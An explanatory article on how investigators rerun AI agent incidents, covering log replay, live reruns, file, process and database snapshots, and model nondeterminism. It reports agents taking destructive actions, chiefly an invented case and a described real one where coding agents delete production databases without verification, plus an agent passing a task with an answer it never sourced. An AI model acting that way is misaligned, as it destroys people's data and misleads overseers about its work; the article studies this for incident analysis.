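# Restoring the outside world to rerun AI agent incidents

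## What does it take to rerun an AI agent incident?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task by using tools to run commands, query databases, open web pages or send messages. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an incident as an event in which the use of an agent causes harm, directly or indirectly, and notes that investigators may need to reconstruct an incident to understand it. Rerunning an incident means returning the model to some point before the harm, usually with one detail changed, and watching what it does next. A developer that still has the model may find it fairly easy to restore, but the outside world is harder to restore because it has changed since the incident and the agent may have damaged it.

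### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the mechanism for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, the program around the model, assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. If the model replies with a tool call, such as one to list the files in a folder, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, possibly for hundreds of tool calls, until the model replies with a message for the user instead.

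Codex resends the accumulated text with every query, and that text is all the model has from the run at a given step. Some of it is unreadable to an investigator. Codex passes along the model's earlier reasoning in encrypted form with a readable summary, and when the conversation grows too long, it replaces the entire conversation with a shorter list that includes another encrypted item. Even the user's complete log may therefore lack part of what the model read.

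The agent's trajectory is the ordered record of the loop. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) identifies four kinds of information in each step: the agent's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it actually took, and the observation it got back. External state is everything outside the model that can affect those observations or what the actions do.

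### A deleted database

In an invented case, a retailer gives an agent access to its cloud account and instructs it to cut storage costs. The agent lists what the company is storing and finds that a database called crm-2 makes up a third of the bill. It queries a monitoring service, which the retailer rents from another firm, and the service reports no connections to crm-2 in 90 days. The report is wrong because engineers moved the database, which holds the live customer records, to a new network address in the spring, and the monitor still checks the old one. The agent writes in the team's chat that crm-2 looks unused and asks whether it can delete the database. A colleague answers "fine by me". The agent deletes crm-2, receives a confirmation and reports the saving.

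The transcript contains the instruction, the price list, the monitor's reply, the two chat messages, the delete command and its confirmation, plus whatever reasoning the platform kept. It leaves out the customer records and the checkout programs that were writing to them at the time. It doesn't mention the change of address, so a reader can't tell that the monitor was broken. It also doesn't show what the colleague was thinking, and she may have thought the question was about a test copy with a similar name. A page in the company's wiki might name crm-2 as the live system. The agent never opened that page, so it isn't in the transcript, but the agent could easily open it in a second run, and somebody would then have to supply it. Ezell and colleagues point out that a browsing agent's log may similarly not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data policy in an earlier session. They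 want developers to keep details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it.

The invented case closely resembles a real incident from April 2026, when a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model deleted the production database and all backups of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The model later "confessed" that it had guessed and skipped verification, Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The confession is text the model generated after the event, not a finding, and it doesn't establish whether a verification step would have stopped the command.

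### The question a rerun answers

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a label assigned from a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it. Language models also do badly at naming the responsible step from a transcript. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, puts the best accuracy at about 14% on Who&When, a benchmark for this task.

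A rerun tests the explanation by changing one thing and checking whether the agent acts differently. Investigators could restore the retailer's systems to the moment before the monitoring query, have the monitor report eleven open connections, and let the agent carry on. If it now leaves crm-2 alone, the false report mattered. If it deletes the database anyway, its ignorance of the connections is a poor explanation. Investigators often ask whether an agent did not know of the harm or did not care, and better monitoring helps only in the first case.

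A change in the agent's behaviour is easier to interpret than no change, because an edit that has no effect may have been too weak for the agent to notice. In Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of break-ins by its Claude models, hints that a target was real didn't change one model's actions, but telling it outright that the target was real mostly stopped it.

### Three parts of the state

Pakhomov and Nijkamp divide the situation to be restored at any step into environment state, process state and agent-visible history. For the retailer, environment state includes the rows in crm-2, the files on its servers and the monitor's settings. Process state includes the running programs' open connections and their positions in any random stream, the sequence of numbers a program uses to make random choices. The agent-visible history is the text in the model's context.

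A reconstruction can restore one of these and miss another. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested snapshots of a benchmark in which tools fail at random. Copies with identical fingerprints still behaved differently from the original run because the snapshot had not stored the position of the random stream. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) gives a physical example from a simulated world where many levels count as solved only after two objects have stayed in contact for a while. Restoring the objects' positions without the contact timers would invalidate the comparison. In the retailer's case, a perfect copy of crm-2 with no checkout programs attached would be an idle database, so the monitor's false report would be true in the reconstruction.

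The division also separates two experiments that look alike. In the first, an investigator rewrites the monitor's reply in the history and leaves the world as it was, which measures the effect of what the agent was shown. But the new reply has to fit the world. If the agent queries the monitor again and the service still reports zero connections, the agent faces a contradiction that wasn't in the original run. The same problem arises when a mistake has already changed the world. If the investigator removes the delete command from the history after the deletion, the agent reads about a database that no longer exists. The second experiment measures everything the mistake did, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp say it requires either restarting before the mistake or changing the history and the world together.

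People who train agents have the same requirement, since they often want to restart a task from the middle. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a model for office-type work and a replay procedure that reconstructs files, services, tools and session state along with the text. The procedure rejects the result if the fingerprints of the state don't match.

### Who controls the outside world

Whether external state can be restored depends largely on who owns it. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) offers a two-part test for software that promises recovery. The system must be the only one able to modify the state, and it must be able to return the state to what it was before. A payment fails the test because the system can record it but can't take it back. Applied loosely to the deleted database, the test gives roughly the following results.

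| External state | In the retailer's case | Who controls it | Can investigators copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Server logs, configuration | The retailer | Yes, from a snapshot or backup |
| Processes | Checkout programs connected to crm-2 | The retailer | Partly: memory and connections count as well as files |
| Databases | The customer records | The retailer | Yes, if an earlier copy survives |
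| Clock and credentials | The date, the agent's access key | The retailer and its cloud provider | The clock is easy to imitate; the key may have expired |
| Web pages | The cloud provider's price list | The site's owner | Only from a saved copy |
| Third-party services | The monitoring service | The vendor | Rarely without the vendor's help |
| People | The colleague in the chat | Themselves | No, only an imitation of their replies |
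| Other agents | A second agent that reads crm-2 overnight | Whoever runs it | Partly: it has a history and state of its own |

To rerun an incident, an investigator has to copy the earlier state of the outside world, which is less demanding than undoing the agent's actions. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) treats an email, a public post, and the deletion of a file in a remote store outside the agent software's control as irreversible. Those categories are right for preventing harm, but an investigator can rerun an incident without unsending the email, by using a copy of the mailbox from before it was sent on a server that doesn't deliver mail.

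Investigators usually can't even copy the state of an outside service. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) notes that most of these services were built for human-paced clients. If a caller triggers a payment by mistake, it can only use an identifier to keep the same request from executing twice and make a second transaction to offset the first. The paper proposes that services offer low-overhead branching, so that an agent could work on a private copy of their state. That would be very useful to investigators, but it is still only a proposal. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it coded.

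Some research systems avoid the difficulty by preventing agents from changing external systems. *Belayer* (2026), a recovery system for agent training, divides an agent's environment into files, runtime state and state in external systems. It restores the first two and uses a sandbox to block changes to the third. Incident investigators can seldom use this approach, because the harm they are investigating is often in those external systems.

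### Log replay, live rerun and fresh simulation

People use "replay" for several procedures that are useful for different questions. Log replay feeds recorded responses back to the agent or its code without running the outside world. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records an agent wherever chance or changing data enters, such as in model replies and tool results, and then serves those records back. Full replay of its six recorded failures needed no model calls and gave identical results over 20 repetitions. For the retailer, log replay could show whether the harness passed the monitor's reply on correctly. It couldn't show what the model would have done with a correct report, because the log only has responses to requests made in the original run. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) similarly points out that an experiment with canned tool responses needs a rule for calls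 that don't match any of them.

A live rerun lets the model choose new actions in a restored or imitated world that responds to them. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, work through a clean case in the simulated back office of an online shop, where agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock. They rebuild the state before a chosen step by re-executing every recorded action from the start, and check that each observation matches the original byte for byte. They replace one action, and the same agent continues from there five times. Five more continuations start from the agent's own original action, as a placebo. The score for a replacement action a′ at step t is

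ρ(t, a′) = (successes after a′)/k − (successes after the original action)/k, with k = 5.

Subtracting the placebo's success rate removes recoveries that would have happened anyway, through luck or the restart itself. Canale and Soulis kept 62 failures from which the agent recovered unaided in only 3.5% of repeats on average. They compared 13 models at proposing corrections, and the best raised the success rate by 51.3 points over the placebo. The method requires a world that is a plain data structure with deterministic tools, and few real incidents happen in such a world.

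A fresh simulation drops the recorded prefix (the steps before the chosen point) and stages a similar situation from the beginning, with another company, another database and another mistaken monitor. It is useful for comparing models or checking a fix, but it gives weaker evidence about why this agent deleted crm-2, because the agent reaches the decision through different steps.

### One run or many

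A rerun can aim to reproduce the original run exactly, with the same words, calls and results. Or it can aim to reproduce only the distribution of behaviour, so that many continuations from the restored state show each outcome about as often as continuations from the original state would have. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) uses this looser standard to define a "forkable" sandbox. Any fixed sequence of actions, up to a stated length, must produce the same distribution of trajectories from the restored copy as from the original.

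A model's output often can't be reproduced exactly when the model runs on a provider's servers. Shah notes that rounding and the grouping of requests on shared hardware can change the output even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove chance from the choice of words, though a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed did replay exactly. Models also change over time, so *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, treats the same prompt a month later as a new experiment.

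How much runs agree depends on whether one compares their decisions or their tool calls. Khatchadourian had Claude Sonnet 4 handle 50 invented data problems three times each. All three runs recorded the same decision in 84% of cases, but they called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case every run ended in "quarantine", but only one had called the tool that escalates to a human. Full agreement also becomes less likely with more runs. An agent that gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1 has a 73% chance of giving the same answer across three runs, and about a 43% chance across eight.

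Questions about the machinery, such as whether the harness garbled the monitor's reply, require the exact run. So does asking whether the agent would have spared crm-2 in this run if the report had been correct and the randomness the same. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) gives a method for doing this with the text itself, by inferring the random noise behind the observed words and then generating again with the same noise and an altered model. Most questions about cause and prevention don't require the exact run, such as whether the false report made deletion more likely, and by how much.

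For those questions, a distribution of outcomes is enough. Suppose the restored agent deletes crm-2 in 16 of 20 unedited continuations, but in only 2 of 20 when the monitor reports correctly. The false report then accounts for most of the risk, even if no continuation matches the original word for word. If the unedited agent had deleted the database in only 2 of 20, the incident would look more like bad luck. A good outcome can also be luck. One of Anthropic's models stopped an attack when it realised that its target was real, but it kept attacking in most of the resampled continuations. A single rerun can't settle these questions, because an agent that deletes the database four times in five will still leave it intact in one rerun out of five.

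## When are the recorded responses enough, and when must the world be able to answer?

Log replay takes fewer resources than any other way of rerunning an incident. It works only while the agent repeats its original requests, so its usefulness depends on how soon the agent makes a new one.

### Recording, matching and stubs

A recorder sits between the agent's harness and everything the harness calls. In the original run, it forwards each request to the model or tool and stores the request with its response. In a replay, the harness starts again from the same instructions, but the recorder returns the stored response to each request without contacting the model or tool. Programmers call a stand-in like this a stub.

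The first request depends only on the starting instructions, so it is the same as before and gets the same response. The second depends on that response and on the harness's code, so it is also the same, and so on to the end of the run. A clock reading or random number that the recorder missed can make a request differ from the original, and the requests after it may then differ too.

Replay software needs a rule for matching each request to a stored response. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system for running agents that matches them using a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the request's content. For a model call, the hash covers the entire request, including the model's name and the tool definitions. For a tool call, it covers the tool's name and arguments. Content alone isn't enough when an agent checks a server, restarts it and checks again, because the two checks are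 identical but the responses differ.

Chronicle, Chawla and Koul's recorder, matches responses to calls by order instead, so the third call to a function gets the third stored response. That handles repeated checks, but if revised code queries two databases in the opposite order, each query gets the other's response. Chronicle stops if a call is missing or added, but Chawla and Koul acknowledge that it doesn't detect reordered calls. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter system, SymTrace, which requires both the position and the content of a request to match.

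Software that compares content also has to ignore some differences, or a timestamp in the prompt would make every request look new. Khatchadourian notes that the order of fields in a request may not matter, but a changed account number usually does, and warns against discarding fields just to make runs agree more often.

Within these limits, replay is reliable and nearly free. For *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), researchers stored every model response, indexed by the full request that produced it. When they had to replace their computer partway through, they used the stored responses to reproduce all the completed runs on the new machine at no cost.

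Recorded responses aren't enough when the agent makes a request that isn't in the log. Suppose an investigator changes the monitor's reply to show eleven open connections and lets the model respond. The model might well send a query to find out which machines hold those connections, and the log has no response because the original run didn't include that query. The software can stop, which ends the experiment just as it becomes informative. It can send the query to the real monitor, which will return current data, even though the database from the incident no longer exists. Or somebody can write a plausible reply, which then has to be consistent with everything else the agent might look up. With that last option, the log replay becomes a live rerun in a very small simulated world.

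Investigators also need to check that an edited response reaches the agent. *NovaFabric* has an experimental mode for substituting recorded results. A substituted model response reaches the program as it reruns, but a substituted tool result changes only the output record. If an investigator used this mode to correct the monitor's report, the correction would appear in the record, but the agent would never have read it.

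### Running new code against an old incident

Chronicle's main operation is cut-point replay, in which the developer picks some calls to run live with new code and serves the rest from the log. In one of its six recorded failures, a customer asks for a trade worth about $1,000, but the order tool treats the figure as a number of shares and sells about $190,000 worth. The test serves the model's first response from the log, then runs the order tool and the second model call live. It fails with the old tool and passes with one that caps order size, because the cap blocks the sale.

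If the developer stubs every call instead, the order tool's code never runs. The stub returns the unsafe result whether or not anyone has fixed the tool, so the test fails either way. Chawla and Koul found this on all six failures, which also included an oversized refund, an email to too many people and the deletion of a production file. Cut-point tests gave the correct result on all six. The same people wrote the failures, the fixes and the tests, so these results show that the mechanism works but not how many faults it would catch elsewhere.

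A test built from a log can show that a fix stops the recorded deletion, but it gives little evidence that the fix would stop a slightly different one. In a further experiment, Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, and the cut-point tests detected 51 of them. No test built from these recordings could have detected another 110, because the changed code either never ran on the recorded input or made the same decision about it. The remaining 31 altered only details that the tests deliberately ignore. None of the undetected changes let the recorded unsafe action through.

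Replaying recorded responses also can't show how the agent would react to being stopped. When a command is blocked, the model receives a refusal that wasn't in the original run, and a real agent might respond by trying another command. Chronicle's benchmark doesn't test this, because it uses simple deterministic programs in place of models. For the same reason, its 20 identical repetitions show that the replay machinery is stable, but not that a real model would respond the same way each time.

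Replay can also be dangerous, because Chronicle records only the calls that a developer has marked, and unmarked calls run live. In an incident like the retailer's, this could cause a second deletion. Chawla and Koul advise using a sandbox for any destructive tool that runs live.

### Replaying up to a point and then going live

SymTrace uses the log to bring an agent back to a chosen step and then lets it continue live. Luan and colleagues write its replay bundle as

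S = ⟨T, s₀, c, G, O, R⟩

where T is the task, s₀ the recorded initial state and c the configuration. G is a graph of which events depended on which, O is the order in which they happened, and R holds the requests and responses. SymTrace restarts the agent system from T, s₀ and c and serves responses from R for as long as every request matches. At the first mismatch it stops, instead of searching ahead for a record that fits. At the target step it can add a correction to the model's prompt, and from there the model and the tools are live.

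The guarantee covers only the part before the target. It requires the same code and configuration, deterministic behaviour between calls, and a complete record of everything that affected the state, including the order in which agents took turns. It doesn't cover the agent's changes to the outside world. Replaying a stored "success" for a write shows the agent the message again but doesn't recreate the object it wrote.

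The live part is therefore sound only if it doesn't depend on such a write, or if somebody has restored the write's effect, either by resetting the environment and repeating the write or by loading a checkpoint of the service. In the retailer's case, suppose an investigator replays past the delete command and then goes live in a test account that still has a copy of crm-2. The agent has read that the database is gone, but if it lists the company's databases, it will find crm-2 there.

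Luan and colleagues tested SymTrace on 536 failures by teams of agents working on web tasks. They reran each failure three times from the beginning and three times from the step where human annotators had located the failure. The same failure recurred in 67.97% of the reruns from the beginning and 80.78% of those from the annotated step. It recurred in all three attempts for 41.42% and 52.43% of cases respectively.

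Every reused step matched the original, so errors in the replayed part can't explain why a fifth of the replays came out differently. One reason is that most of the replayed parts were short, with two or three steps in 71% of cases. Replay raised the recurrence rate by 9.8 percentage points in those cases, but by 25.7 points where it could reuse at least nine steps. Another reason is that the live world could respond differently. In one case, Wikipedia returned a page in the original run but an error for too many requests in the replay. Luan and colleagues didn't exclude failures that depended on unrestored external state, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that state from the model's own variation. A language model judged whether each failure was the same one, and a check of 72 verdicts found five clear errors, all of them recurrences that it had missed.

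The repair results show why a successful rerun should be interpreted cautiously. Adding a targeted correction at a suspicious step repaired 20.15% of failures in one attempt, compared with 6.90% for up to three full reruns without guidance. Replay alone doesn't explain the difference, since a generic instruction at a random step repaired only 3.73%. Luan and colleagues also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. In another case, the agent passed on a rerun by answering that it snowed on 30% of Chicago's recent New Year's Eves, although it had never found the weather data and said it was relying on general patterns.

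### How soon a run leaves its log

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how quickly a run departs from its log when a different model takes over. This matters for routers, which send each step of a task to the cheapest adequate model, because developers often test them by looking up what each model did in separate logged runs.

The experiment ran a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, using a small and a large Qwen3 model at temperature zero. Gonuguntla picked points 30% and 70% of the way through each recorded run and rebuilt the files by rerunning the recorded commands in a fresh container. The other model then continued one copy of the run, while the original model continued a control copy. The rebuilding was close to exact, and in 707 of 708 branches every rerun command gave its original return code.

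The table gives the share of the logged actions after the fork that came before the new run's first departure from the log.

| Who continues the run | Fork at 30% | Fork at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Small model replaced by large | 3.2% | 34.4% |
| Small model continues (control) | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Large model replaced by small | 8.0% | 39.4% |
| Large model continues (control) | 73.8% | 85.8% |

After an early swap, an evaluator relying on the log would score 92–97% of the later decisions against a state that never occurred. About three-quarters of early swaps departed from the log at the first action. This measure compares exact command strings, so even a harmless difference in wording ends the match. But the logs were also a poor guide to whether a switched run would solve its task. In all five cases where either the prediction or the result was a success, the prediction was wrong.

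An incident investigator normally keeps the same model, so these swap figures don't show how soon a rerun would depart from its log. In the controls, which are closer to that case, the small model departed from its own log over 90% of the time and the large one about half the time. Gonuguntla ran the two models with different methods of compressing their weights, so the gap may come from the serving software as much as from the models. None of the 359 controls changed whether the agent solved the task, but this is weak evidence that departures don't affect outcomes, because the original runs solved at most 3% of their tasks.

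### Why a model departs from its own log

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. It gives each candidate token i a score zᵢ, and the sampling step picks that token with probability

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. As T approaches zero, the candidate with the highest score wins every time. At higher settings the same model with the same history can pick a different word, and a different word can lead to a different command.

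*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's hosted model gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time, even at temperature zero. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks, and the underlying probabilities it returned also fluctuated.

The cause is the rounding that Shah mentions. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A provider's server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, quoted in Willison (2025), identifies changing server load, which changes the batch size,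 as the main reason that hosted models' outputs vary. The differences in rounding are tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they can change the chosen token when the top two scores are close.

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that changing only the load altered a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%). An agent may call its model hundreds of times, and a different answer to any of those calls can change what the agent does from then on.

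Like batching, reusing saved work can change a model's output. Servers save their work on the start of a conversation and reuse it when the next request begins the same way, as an agent's requests nearly always do. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect by sending requests one at a time. With reuse switched off, every token repeated in all ten configurations. With it on, one model's output differed from its run without reuse in 37.4% of agent episodes at 16-bit precision, and in 82.5% when the model was compressed to four bits. Restoring the saved work made each kind of run repeat exactly. The server therefore holds state that affects the agent's behaviour but isn't in the agent's requests.

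A small difference in a model's wording can decide whether an agent succeeds. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents. For one model, two runs first differed at a median of token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature zero. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, a model wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a bug and then phrased the next sentence differently. One run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and fixed the bug. The runs diverged before any tool had responded, so the outside world can't have caused the divergence.

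How often repeated runs diverge varies a lot between models. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on 50.5% of tasks, compared with 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5.

An investigator might set the temperature to zero to get steadier reruns, but that can change the behaviour under investigation. Bjarnason and colleagues' DeepSWE agent solved 31.4% of its tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. Some recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, don't accept a temperature setting. The recorded setting may also be wrong. Khatchadourian's logs listed a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, but the requests didn't include one.

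Whoever runs the servers can make a model's output independent of the other requests in its batch. Xin and colleagues did this at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes. This would make new reruns agree with each other, but it wouldn't recover the original run, which shared its batches with requests that nobody recorded, so investigators still need unedited reruns as a control.

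### Which questions a log can answer

Investigators can answer a question from the log alone if it contains every response the answer depends on. If they can also run the model, they can give it a complete recorded history and see what it tends to do next, because the model needs no outside response to choose an action. If the answer depends on the response to a new request, they need a world that can respond.

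| Question about the deleted database | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|
| Did the harness pass the monitor's report to the model unaltered? | The log |
| Would a rule requiring a manager's approval have blocked this delete command? | The log and the new code |
| After the same messages, how often does the model issue the delete command next? | The log and the model |
| Does a report of eleven connections change the model's next action? | The log and the model |
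| Would the agent then have left crm-2 alone? | A world that can respond |
| Would it have tried another route after a refusal? | A world that can respond |
| Was the monitor's report false? | Evidence from outside the log, such as the network settings |

For questions about the next action, it matters which step is rerun. Shah points out that an agent has usually decided on a harmful action before the step that carries it out. Once the colleague had written "fine by me", the model may have been almost certain to delete crm-2, so resampling that action 20 times would reveal little about why. Rerunning from the monitor's report is more informative, but the agent's next action there was only a chat message. If the model now words its question differently, whether it deletes the database depends on the colleague's reply, and the log has only her reply to the original question.

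## How can files, processes and databases be put back?

A reconstructed world needs a starting state before it can respond to new requests. For systems that a company runs itself, investigators can restore that state from a copy made before the harm, if one exists. Otherwise they can rebuild it by repeating the recorded actions from a known starting point. No single method captures everything, so an incident like the retailer's would need several together.

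### File system snapshots

Copying a large disk can take hours, and programs keep changing the files in the meantime. A copy-on-write snapshot avoids both problems because it copies nothing at first. The file system keeps the existing blocks of data for the snapshot. When a program later changes a block, the file system writes the new version somewhere else and points the live system to it. If an agent changes 4 KB of a 1 GB log, keeping the old version takes about 4 KB of extra space.

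Some systems use layers instead of blocks. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox for coding agents that keeps files in a stack of layers, where only the top layer can be changed. To take a snapshot, DeltaBox freezes the top layer and adds an empty one above it. To restore a snapshot, it switches to the earlier stack, which takes about 0.2 milliseconds however old the snapshot is. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes another copy-on-write file system, which creates a new branch in constant time.

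A file snapshot leaves out everything that exists only in memory. *TenonAgent* (2026) lists three conditions under which this doesn't matter: the agent's conversation and progress are stored outside the sandbox, every action runs as a new process and that process has completely ended, and all lasting changes are in designated folders. A coding agent that runs one command at a time may meet these conditions. The retailer's servers don't, because the checkout programs held connections to crm-2 throughout.

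### Snapshots of running programs

CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace) is a Linux tool that saves and restores running programs. It pauses a program along with any programs it has started, and writes their memory, position in the code and list of open files to disk. To restore them, it creates new processes, loads the saved memory and reopens each file by its path. The saved image doesn't normally include the contents of those files, so somebody has to restore matching copies first. It also can't include the far end of a network connection, which is on another machine.

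DeltaBox works around this by keeping the agent's connection to its language model in a separate process, which it never rolls back. At each checkpoint, the agent's process makes a frozen duplicate of itself, which shares its memory until either one changes it. DeltaBox can later restore the program by resuming a copy of the duplicate, which is faster than using CRIU. This works only for single-threaded processes, so DeltaBox falls back on CRIU for others.

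A virtual machine snapshot includes the operating system as well as the programs. Firecracker, Amazon's open-source software for running small virtual machines, saves the machine's memory and the state of its virtual processor and devices. The disk is a separate file that the operator has to copy at the same moment.

Firecracker's documentation warns that machines started from the same snapshot all begin with the same random state, so they may generate the same "unique" identifiers or encryption keys. Recent Linux kernels can detect that they have been restored and reseed their own random number generator, but a program that uses its own generator continues from the state saved in the snapshot.

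This duplication can help or harm an investigation. An exact replay needs the original random state, so automatic reseeding would spoil it. But if an investigator starts 20 continuations from one snapshot to measure how often the agent deletes crm-2, each copy needs a fresh seed. Otherwise, a tool that picks a server at random may make the same pick in all 20, and the results will look more uniform than they should.

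### Restoring a database to a chosen second

Investigators can often restore a database to a past moment that they choose after the incident. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, records each change in a write-ahead log before changing its main files, so that it can recover from a crash. If the company also archives this log and occasionally makes a full copy of the database, called a base backup, it can restore the database to almost any moment since that copy.

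Suppose the retailer made a base backup of crm-2 at 02:00 and the agent deleted the database at 14:07:31. An administrator loads the backup on a new server and has PostgreSQL apply the logged changes in order, stopping at 14:07:30. The backup may be inconsistent, with some files older than others, because PostgreSQL may have been running while they were copied. Applying the log from the start of the backup corrects these differences.

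This method depends on an unbroken log stored somewhere the deletion didn't reach. It restores only data committed by the chosen moment. Unfinished transactions, temporary tables, locks and connections are lost. One smaller difference is that the first new record after a recovery may skip some numbers, because PostgreSQL logs the numbers it assigns to new records in batches of 32.

When there is no usable log, software can record how to undo each change as it happens. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places a proxy between the agent and the database. When the agent changes a row, the proxy saves the old values in the same transaction so it can write them back later. This reverses only changes made through the proxy. Orders that customers placed in the meantime would remain, so the database wouldn't fully return to the state in which the agent found it.

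A restoration can also fail without an error message. Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated phone and web apps. The program kept using a version cached in memory instead of the restored files, and it reported no error. They noticed only because they compared fingerprints of the data afterwards.

### Copies from different moments

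Copies of a database and related files made at different times can together show a state that never existed. Suppose an administrator copies the crm-2 database at 12:00:00 and the files at 12:00:05. In between, the checkout program records order 8841 in the database at 12:00:02 and writes the invoice to a file at 12:00:03. Each copy is accurate for the moment it was made, but together they show an invoice for an order that isn't in the database. An agent that found this might reasonably conclude that somebody had deleted the order.

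The copies don't have to come from the same instant. If the administrator had copied the files at 12:00:00 and the database at 12:00:05, the pair would have contained an order without an invoice, which was the real situation for a second. What matters is that no copy contains the effect of something that another copy lacks. Computer scientists call a set of copies that meets this condition a consistent cut. Write e′ ≺ e if event e′ happened before e and could have influenced it. A set of events C is a consistent cut if

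e ∈ C and e′ ≺ e together imply e′ ∈ C.

The invoice depends on the order, so a cut that includes the invoice must include the order. Copying the files first works here because orders don't depend on invoices. It would fail if new files could also change the database, as when a program imports an uploaded price list.

The simplest way to get a consistent cut is to stop all changes while copying. DeltaBox waits until the agent has finished an action and its process is idle, then saves the files and memory together. Planarian also takes its snapshots between tool calls. Both systems pause only the agent, so the retailer's customers would still be placing orders during the copy. To stop those changes too, the retailer would have to close its checkout after each of several hundred tool calls, which no shop would do.

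Chandy and Lamport's 1985 algorithm produces a consistent cut without pausing the system. Each component saves its state, then sends a marker to every component it communicates with before sending anything else. The receiver uses the marker to separate messages sent before the sender's snapshot from those sent after it. The snapshot also includes messages that were in transit. The algorithm needs every component to take part, which is hard to arrange among ordinary business programs.

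A database log makes it easier to match the database to the copied files. The files are fixed at the moment they were copied, but the administrator can use the log to restore crm-2 to that moment, 12:00:05. Clocks on two servers may differ by a few seconds, so it is safer to match the copies using something that appears in both, such as the last invoice number.

The agent's own history has to fit the cut as well. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, build on Chandy and Lamport's model to describe what an agent faces after a rollback. In slightly simplified notation, the restored situation is

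X = (S_K, ρ, W_now)

where S_K holds the saved states of the components that the checkpoint covers, ρ is whatever state the remaining components are in, and W_now is the outside world at the time of the rollback. Even a perfect checkpoint therefore gives the agent a mixture of past and present. In one of their examples, a coding agent removes malware from a project, scans the files and records that they are clean. If a rollback restores the files from before the removal but keeps the later conversation, the agent may release the malware as verified software. Cline, a coding agent, lets users restore files and conversation separately, so this combination takes only one wrong choice.

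Recovery tools can also add new information to the agent's history. After a rollback, Planarian gives the agent a description of the restored state and the outcomes of earlier attempts, so it won't repeat its mistakes. *ACRFence* (2026) describes a safeguard that stops a restored agent from making an irreversible call that differs from the original, and shows it the earlier record. Both features make sense for recovery, but an investigator would have to turn them off, because the agent in the original incident had no warning of how its run would end.

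### Rebuilding a state by repeating the actions

Canale and Soulis and Gonuguntla restored their environments by running the agent's recorded actions again, a method called prefix re-execution. It needs no snapshot from the middle of the run, and if the actions are deterministic, it rebuilds the files and any running programs together. It can also restore state that a snapshot misses, such as the position in a random number stream. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that position by giving both runs the same seed and repeating the actions.

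The method recreates only what the agent did. Customers and engineers put the data into crm-2, so repeating the agent's commands on an empty server wouldn't bring back the customer records. Investigators would first have to restore the database from its backup, and also add any changes that other people made during the run. Commands can also give different results the second time. For example, a command to install the latest version of a package may fetch a newer one.

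Repeating an action can also be harmful if it sent an email or made a payment. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes Crab, a checkpointing system that supplies cached responses so that a restored agent doesn't repeat completed actions. As with SymTrace, investigators have to restore the effects of those actions separately.

*Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses prefix re-execution to build a benchmark for finding the step that caused a failure. It replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, inserts an error and lets the agent continue. It keeps the case only if the run now fails, as *ReCast* (2026) explains. The inserted error is then labelled as the cause, so the label comes from a test rather than from someone's reading of the transcript. The benchmark contains 12,326 failed trajectories produced this way from 26 existing benchmarks.

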